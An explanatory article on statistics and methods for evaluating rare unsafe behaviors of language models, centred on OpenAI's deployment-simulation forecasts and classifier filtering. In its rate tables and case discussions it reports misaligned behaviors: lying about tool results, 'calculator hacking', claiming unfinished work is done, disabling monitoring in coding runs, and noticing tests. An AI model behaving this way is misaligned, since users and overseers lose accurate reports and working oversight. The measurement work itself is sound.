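# Building safety evaluations for behaviors that are rare in natural data

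## Why an ordinary test set misses rare behaviors

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves on inputs that might lead it to give a harmful or unwanted answer. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT might give a working recipe for a poison, encourage a user's delusion, or falsely report that it has run a program. The evaluator collects a set of inputs and has the model under test (the target model) answer them. A grader, either a person or a second model, then decides whether each answer shows the behavior of concern (the target behavior). The result is usually the number of bad answers out of the total number of tries. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish many of the results in system cards, the technical documents released with new models.

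*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused purposes of safety testing. One is to stress-test a model in situations that hardly ever arise, and the other is to learn which misbehaviors it has and how often they will occur in use. One example is enough for the first purpose. If a prompt reliably makes the model explain how to culture a pathogen, the model can do so, however many harmless answers it gives to other prompts. Estimating a rate also requires knowing how many messages the model receives in ordinary use. If a tester succeeds in thirty of forty attacks, the result depends on the tester's skill as much as on the model, and it doesn't give the rate in use because ordinary users do not send those forty messages.

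Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to a United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, a behavior that occurs once in a million requests would turn up about 2,500 times a day, but a test set of a few thousand prompts would almost certainly contain no case of it.

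### Two kinds of rarity

A failure can be rare for two reasons. The input that triggers it may be rare, even though the model handles that input badly much of the time. Or the input may be ordinary but only rarely lead to a bad answer, because a language model normally picks each piece of text at random from a probability distribution and so can answer the same question differently on every run. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate axes of evaluation and observe that most existing work varies the inputs but takes only one or a few answers from each.

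Conversations about acute mental illness are an example of the first kind. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would then contain one such message on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. Evaluators could learn almost nothing from that sample about how the model responds to people in that state.

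The second kind is easiest to see in code. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, asked a small open model to complete one line of a program that compares two secret tokens. The safe comparison takes the same time whatever the tokens are. A plain equality test also works, but its running time can leak information about the secret. The prompt is ordinary and never changes. The model nearly always writes the safe version but fails at a rate so low that 2,000 attempts typically contain no failure.

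Jones and colleagues call the quantity behind this second kind the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one fixed input produces the target behavior when the evaluator samples the model's answer. A single answer is a poor guide to that chance. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared one answer per prompt with the majority verdict over 20 runs. The two disagreed on about 7.5% of prompts, mostly ones where the model's behavior varied between runs. When the harmful answer is very rare, one sample will nearly always miss it. Angell and colleagues report queries whose first harmful answer appears only after 10,000 samples or more.

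The two kinds combine into one formula. Divide all the inputs a model receives into types that do not overlap and together cover everything. Then

**overall rate = sum over input types of (share of traffic × elicitation probability)**

where the elicitation probability of a type is the average over the inputs of that type, in the proportions in which users really send them. With types so fine that each holds a single input, the formula reduces to the average elicitation probability across traffic.

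Two hypothetical models show why the split matters. Model A fails on one in ten messages of a certain kind, and that kind makes up one in 100,000 messages. Model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any message. Both have an overall failure rate of one in a million, so a test with 10,000 random messages and one answer to each will almost surely find no failures in either. If the evaluator instead writes 200 prompts of the kind that triggers Model A's failures, Model A will fail about 20 times and Model B very likely never. If the evaluator samples ten million answers to one everyday prompt, Model B will fail about ten times and Model A never. Each of these two designs misses one model's failures, so an evaluator who doesn't know which kind of rarity is present has to look for both.

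The formula overstates the rate of bad answers if the elicitation probability comes from unusually hard cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also reports that an updated GPT-5 gave fully compliant answers 91% of the time on a test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. Multiplying 0.05% by the remaining 9% gives 45 bad answers per million messages. But OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. The elicitation probability for typical cases is presumably a good deal lower than 9%.

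### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose each test is an independent draw from real traffic and shows the target behavior with probability p. The chance that none of n tests shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. If the behavior occurs once in a million requests, 10,000 tests have a 1% chance of showing even one case. A service with a billion requests a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily. A service with a million requests a day would average one case daily, with a 63% chance of at least one on a given day.

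Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, tabulated this probability for common test set sizes. AdvBench, a widely cited list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100. The bottom row of the table below extends the same formula to a rate of one in a million.

| True rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
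|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.98% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

*Chance that a test set contains no failure at all, by true failure rate and number of independent tests.*

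Kaur partly defends ordinary benchmarks. If a model fails once in a hundred tries (the top row), 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Ordinary benchmarks start to become unreliable when the failure rate is about one in a thousand, and they are useless for detecting failures well before the rate falls to one in a million.

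The table also makes the test sets look somewhat better than they are, because it assumes independent draws. Benchmark writers tend to produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt safely will probably do the same with others from that template. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 2,100 prompts provide about as much information as 620 independent ones.

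The same calculation run backwards gives an upper limit on the rate after a clean test. Find the largest p at which a clean run of n tests would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. If n independent tests show no case, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/n. Kaur credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and it is familiar in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, and described it as a good approximation for n above 30.

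If a model answers all 520 AdvBench prompts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study of scheming that found no misgrading by OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 930. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

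The bound depends only on n. Any two models that pass the same test with no failures get the same bound, even if one fails a thousand times as often as the other. Reichherzer and colleagues, who write that "zero is not a rate," give a coding example. They compared a base model with a version that had extra training meant to make the insecure comparison rarer. After 2,000 runs each, both models typically had zero failures, so the test could not show whether the extra training had done anything. Measuring the two rates by direct counting took a few hundred thousand runs. Drug safety specialists can make the opposite error when they read the bound as an estimate. Regulatory guidance has them use the rule of three to assign frequencies to certain side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the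 stated frequency can be higher than the true one.

To measure a rate, as opposed to bounding it, the evaluator has to see cases. The number of cases in n tests has mean np and, when p is small, variance very close to np. Its standard deviation is therefore √(np), and dividing by the mean gives the relative standard error of the estimated rate:

relative standard error ≈ √(np) / np = 1/√(np)

The relative precision of an estimated rate depends only on the expected number of cases. A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 cases, which takes 100 million tests if the behavior occurs once in a million. A rougher estimate needs far fewer tests. Ten million tests yield ten cases on average, and ten observed cases determine the rate to within about a factor of two either way at 95% confidence. That would be enough for many release decisions, which often depend on whether the rate is nearer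 one in a million or one in ten thousand.

Comparing two models also takes many prompts. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The number needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so detecting the same halving from one in a million takes roughly 37 million prompts per model.

### An older version of the problem

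In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

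That assumes a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20% at 95% confidence, the fleet would have to be involved in 96 deaths (close to the 100 cases above, because a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side). Kalra and Paddock estimate that this would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 without a death. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its death rate was about 230 per 100 million miles, some 200 times the human rate.

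Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that self-driving cars are safe, and that developers would need other methods, such as simulation, accelerated testing and tests built around chosen scenarios. Evaluators of language models have reached a similar conclusion. They can run copies of a model in parallel, so collecting a hundred million answers takes money and computing power rather than the centuries the cars needed. But a car on a public road meets real traffic without anyone planning it, while somebody has to supply a language model with a hundred million prompts that resemble real use and then grade the answers.

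### A rate of what, and in which traffic

All of this assumes that the evaluator has decided what counts as one trial, which is usually a message, a conversation or a user. The same events produce different rates depending on that choice. For example, OpenAI reports that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the second uses a narrower definition as well as a different unit.

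The two rates can still be compared. The United Nations University summary gives more than 700 million weekly users and 2.5 billion daily messages, or about 25 messages per user per week. If each message independently had a 0.05% chance of containing an indicator, about 1.2% of users would send at least one in a week, eight times the reported share. Part of the gap must come from the narrower definition. The rest is presumably because a small number of people send many such messages each. Multiplying a per-message rate by the number of messages per user therefore doesn't give the per-user rate, and a developer who wants to know how many people a failure reaches has to count users from the start.

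Mixing units, such as prompts and answers, can make a published result unusable. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. The testers had sampled five answers to each prompt. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and the rate per answer can't be calculated because the card gives no count of such responses among the 1,640 sampled. The problem is worse in attack campaigns. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert, each shaped by the reply to the last, as one trial, so using a hundred as the denominator inflates the sample size a hundredfold.

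Evaluators also need to fix the reference distribution in advance. This is the population of inputs for which the rate is supposed to hold, such as last month's chat traffic. Williams and colleagues are unusually explicit about theirs. They used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, API traffic, the coding tool Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. Their graders labeled only the last answer in each conversation. The resulting rates therefore describe final answers in those conversations, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the rates represent other traffic less well.

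The rule of three needs a reference distribution because it bounds a failure rate, which is defined only relative to a distribution of inputs. Finding no failures on one population of inputs implies nothing about another unless something links the two, since all the failures could occur on inputs that are rare in the test set but common among real users. To see how much the populations differ in practice, Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use. Benchmarks of harmful requests may well be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that would settle the question.

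A large sample does not solve the problem. For its o1 model, OpenAI ran an automatic deception monitor over answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts and flagged 0.17% of them. That is about 170 cases, enough to estimate the flag rate on synthetic prompts with a relative standard error under 8%, but OpenAI did not state how that rate relates to the rate among users. The rate among users also changes with what they ask. If a news event makes a triggering kind of question five times as common, that kind contributes five times as many failures to the overall rate, even though the model has not changed.

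Evaluators have four main strategies for obtaining rare cases. With random sampling, they grade conversations drawn from real traffic, either as recorded or with new
responses from a new model (deployment simulation). This preserves the proportions of real traffic but requires the sample sizes worked out above. With filtering, they run a classifier or search rule that takes little compute over a very large collection of conversations and send only the suspicious ones to the grader. With synthetic generation, they have a language model write inputs of the triggering kind, which gives them thousands where real traffic might supply a handful. With adversarial search, they keep altering inputs until the target model fails. This finds failures quickly, but the success rate depends on the search as much as on the model.

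## Sampling real conversations at random

If every message in a month's traffic has the same chance of being sampled, the share of bad answers in the sample will on average equal the share in the traffic. Uniform sampling therefore distorts the measured rate less than filtering, synthetic generation or adversarial search does. The evaluator doesn't need to predict where failures will occur or correct the rate afterwards, and may find failures that nobody thought to test for.

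Recorded conversations contain the answers of a model already in use, so a developer who samples them learns about a new model's failures only after users have encountered them. Deployment simulation avoids this delay by having the new model respond to old conversations before its release.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, follow five steps:

1. **Sample.** Draw user messages uniformly from the current model's recent traffic. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
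2. **Regenerate.** Have the candidate model write the next answer, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Audit.** Run an automated search over the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the list of tracked categories.
4. **Freeze and forecast.** Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each category, and grade the answers. The share of bad answers is the forecast.
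5. **Check.** After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

Sampling by message gives long conversations more chances of selection than short ones, so the rates are per answer, not per conversation. Freezing the graders ensures that a change in the grading prompt can't cause a gap between forecast and outcome. It also means that the graders' errors affect both numbers, so close agreement shows that the forecast was good but doesn't show that the graded rate is accurate.

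The method simulates only one answer per conversation. Any earlier answers in the prefix come from the old model, and the user never reacts to the new model's answer. Preliminary experiments with several simulated turns brought no meaningful improvement. Still, a model that gradually encourages dependence over a long conversation would do part of its harm in turns that the simulation leaves out.

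The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All came from the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason at length before answering. Williams and colleagues made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. They used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader and tracked eleven kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and help with violent crime, and nine kinds of misaligned behavior, most of them forms of deception.

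### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The correlation is high partly because some categories are always far more common than others, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88, while the rates measured earlier for GPT-5.2 correlate with those same real rates at about 0.87. By this measure, a developer who skipped the simulation and reused the previous model's rates would have done about as well.

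| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
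| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

*Cases per 100,000 answers in nine of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked.*

The previous model's rate was also one of the two baselines in the study's formal tests. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by its negative log-likelihood,

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where K is the number of cases among N real answers. Lower is better. On average the true rate gets the best score, and the penalty grows steeply when a forecast is close to zero and many cases turn up anyway. The simulation beat the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A few categories dominate that average. The rate of lying about tools (misstating what a tool returned, or inventing a result) tripled, and the forecast was nearly exact. Large misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking more than cancelled the gain.

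In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Bad luck in sampling can't explain this gap, since 200,000 conversations would contain about three cases at the forecast rate and about 70 at the real one.

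Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed. It came closer to the new rate than the previous rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The first comparison is somewhat unfair to the baseline, since the previous rate is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in those 11 categories, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be.

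The other baseline was Challenging Prompts, a benchmark that OpenAI reports in its system cards. It contains real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave and covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Across these categories and the three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

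The whole gap comes from five occasions. Three concern extremism. No model in the comparison had failed any of the benchmark's extremism prompts, so its results stayed the same while the real rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, fell to 0.8 and rose to 4.6. The other two concern violent wrongdoing, where benchmark results got worse while behavior in real use improved. With the smaller changes included, random sampling scores 20 of 27 and the benchmark 16 of 27. The evidence favors random sampling, but 13 occasions in nine related categories is a small sample.

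Challenging Prompts gives failure percentages on hard cases, which have to be converted into rates in real traffic. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales between the benchmark's failure rate and the real rate for the three earlier models, then used it to estimate the real rate for GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000 and the simulation predicted 12.0, while the real rate was 11.4. The simulation scored better in six of the nine categories.

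### Corrections to the preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses, scoring rule and forecasts. They filed the first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 to users. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. These were still blind to the results, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

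After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. One was an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, a copying error that made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was.

| Forecasts | Against the previous rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
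| March 6, before release | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, mistakes corrected | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

*The two preregistered comparisons at each stage of the study. The p-values refer to the average score, not to the number of categories.*

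The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If neither method were better, the difference in score for each category would be equally likely to favor either. Nine categories give 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of signs, and 24 of these favor the simulation at least as much as the observed result does, so p = 24/512 = 0.047.

That is just under the customary 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say that readers should not treat it as confirmation. A p-value limits the risk of a false alarm only if researchers settle the analysis before they see the data, and here they changed its inputs afterwards. Both changes worsened their own method's results, so there is little reason to suspect that they steered the outcome. But the March forecasts, the only ones truly made before release, are not significant on either test.

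OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported early estimates from the simulation. It estimated that 99.9534% of answers complied with the harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. The real rate was 63.4 per 100,000. The April forecast of 36.5, which came from the supposedly more realistic simulation, was therefore less accurate than the early estimate in this category.

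### An unfaithful environment or changed inputs

A forecast can miss because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic as well as on those from GPT-5.2. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's prefixes, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

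r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The first factor on the right compares simulation with reality for the same model and the same traffic, so it isolates the effect of the environment. The second changes only the source of the prefixes. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the worst misses. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one serving real users, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because developers can fix this kind of error, unlike errors that come from not knowing in advance what users will ask.

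Changes in traffic still matter. The rate in a category often varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than it did between one model and the next. Some of that variation comes from updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model), which makes it hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a long window and now think the most recent traffic might have worked better.

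A bias in the environment can also mislead a developer who compares a new model's forecast with the old model's real rate. The GPT-5.4 forecasts implied a change from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. Five of these moved in the implied direction, but harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking rose when the forecasts implied a fall. Comparing simulations of the old and new models cancels any bias the simulations share. For harassment, the simulated rate barely changed, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate rose by only about 13%.

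OpenAI moved toward such comparisons in its later system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) still called the pipeline experimental and acknowledged "significant biases" in some estimates. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, with one of GPT-5.5. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The significance threshold was a loose 0.1 with no correction for multiple comparisons, so up to one in ten unchanged categories would show a significant change by chance.

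The median gap between simulation and reality for GPT-5.5 was then a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. But OpenAI had changed the pipeline so much since April that it could not fairly check its published GPT-5.5 forecasts against real outcomes. Those forecasts therefore remain untested, and the detailed evidence for the method's accuracy still comes mainly from the GPT-5.4 study.

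Agents that write code are harder to simulate. One task can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools, and an unreleased model running on live systems might cause the damage the evaluator wants to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated session side by side and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

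OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports using simulated tools. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitoring model flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misbehavior means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. If the flags are independent, sampling error alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. OpenAI could include only tasks whose conversation and files it could recover, so the sample does not represent all internal coding work. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

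### How rare a new failure the audit can find

Forecasting applies only to categories already on the list. Williams and colleagues also worked out how common an unknown kind of failure would have to be for the audit to find it reliably. They assumed the audit catches every kind of failure that occurs at least ten times in the sample. They had about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's real traffic.

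Ten cases in 700,000 is a rate of 0.0014%, but that is not yet the threshold. A failure with exactly this rate would produce ten cases on average and fewer than ten about 46% of the time. The expected number has to be high enough to make a shortfall unlikely. Williams and colleagues allowed a total risk of 5% and assumed that there were at most ten new kinds of failure, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the smallest rate θ for which

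Pr[fewer than 10 cases in N samples] ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

The number of cases almost exactly follows a Poisson distribution. A Poisson variable with mean 20 has a 0.5% chance of falling below ten, so the expected number of cases, Nθ, has to be 20. With N = 700,000, θ is 20/700,000 ≈ 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. A failure just below this rate could occur 28,000 times a day in a service that gives a billion answers daily.

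The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new kind of misbehavior. How much this result means depends on the assumption of perfect detection, for which there is little evidence. Williams and colleagues know of only one novel failure in these releases, calculator hacking, which was fairly common. Their audit would have caught it in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but that test was retrospective.

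The figure of one in 35,000 also applies to the check after release. Before release, the team had about 200,000 prefixes from GPT-5.2, which by the same reasoning gives a threshold of about one in 10,000. OpenAI sets a much lower limit, saying the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 contains only one case on average.

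### Old public chats as a substitute

Only the developer has access to the private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with public data to see whether outsiders could manage without it. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its compilers gave people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final answers for 100,000 randomly chosen conversations.

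The WildChat estimates were good considering that the chats were two to three years old. Their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower real rate in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The WildChat estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Comparing models within each category is a better test, because common categories tend to stay common. Within categories, the rank correlation between the models' WildChat rates and real rates averaged 0.57, so old chats evidently carry some information about how models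 differ. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on these chats at a rate similar to its real one, although the models that originally took part in them did not show this behavior.

Outside evaluators also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge deception. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it, the average error for misaligned behavior grew only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a grader that sees only a confident answer can't easily tell whether the model was uncertain.

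Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, which include lying about tools, claiming unfinished work is done, and promising to work in the background. They report errors about 37 times larger for these categories than for the others. That is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 times for misaligned behavior, since these six make up most of that group. The larger figure probably comes from a calculation that gives heavy weight to categories with almost no cases. Forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for small counts. The likely reason is that WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

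An outsider could therefore use WildChat for a first estimate of how often ordinary conversational failures occur, accurate to within a factor of a few in most categories, but should not rely on it for agents. It is not known whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models. Its conversations and the real rates in both studies all come from ChatGPT, so it may predict rates for OpenAI's models unusually well.

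### What random sampling can't reach

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing even one case. They suggest that future versions could sample suspicious conversations more heavily and correct for the skew afterwards.

No correction helps when the relevant conversations do not exist yet. The forecasts hold for the kind of traffic that supplied the prefixes, but a new tool, a world event or a change in privacy settings can alter that traffic. Old prefixes worked well across the GPT-5 releases because the models were close enough to one another, but Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same after a sudden jump in capability. People don't ask a chatbot to manage their email if they know it can't, so its logs contain no requests that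 could lead a more capable successor to delete the wrong messages.

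## Filtering large collections of conversations with a classifier

A developer with ten million stored conversations can seldom afford to have a person or a large model grade them all. A cheap classifier that passes only suspicious conversations to the grader can find dozens of cases of a behavior that a random sample of the same cost would probably miss entirely.

The simplest filter is a keyword search. An embedding search converts each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and returns those nearest to known examples of the target behavior. A classifier trained on labeled examples gives each text a score. A small language model can also read everything and pass the doubtful conversations to a large one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used this last method to look for conversations in which Anthropic's model Claude might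 distort users' beliefs, make their moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model, read about 1.5 million conversations sampled at random from one week of December 2025 and passed 110,233 of them (7.35%) to the larger Claude Opus 4.5 for grading.

An evaluator can run the classifier on the user's messages, the model's answers or both. Running it on the answers finds failures of the model that wrote them. To find conversations in which a new model might fail, the evaluator has to select conversations based on the user's messages and then have the new model respond, as in deployment simulation.

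A filter's precision is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases, and its recall is the share of true cases that it flags. Lowering the score needed for a flag raises recall but usually lowers precision. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall on conversations about mental health. Grading the flagged conversations shows the filter's precision. Recall is much harder to measure because it also depends on the unflagged conversations, which nobody has graded.

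### Which cases a filter misses

Some of the best evidence on how well filters work comes from research on hate speech, where people have labeled large random samples in full. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each of 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The researchers then ranked the tweets by the scores of the best public filter for each language or country. Reviewing the top 1% would have caught only 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most samples. Catching more than 80% would have meant reviewing at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English.

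An average sample of 20,000 tweets has 140 hateful ones, and the 1% that the filters score highest would contain between 28 and 56 of them. An evaluator who reported the rate among these flagged tweets would give a figure of 14% to 28%, at least 20 times the true rate of 0.7%. Dividing the confirmed cases by all 20,000 tweets would give 0.14% to 0.28%, less than half the true rate. The filters were those available in August 2024, and a current language model would presumably find more of the hateful tweets.

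Annotators also disagreed more often about the missed tweets, so the filters were better at finding the clear cases. Hate against political groups was over-represented among the misses in 10 of the 12 samples, and in most of those it was also rarer in the research datasets than on Twitter. Tonneau and colleagues found that filters performed better where the mix of targets in the research datasets resembled the mix on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labeled data made no significant difference. Twelve samples are few for such a comparison, but the result suggests that including examples of every kind of case matters more than having a large number of examples. For example, a filter trained only on failures from models before GPT-5.1 would have had no examples of calculator hacking, which GPT-5.1 introduced.

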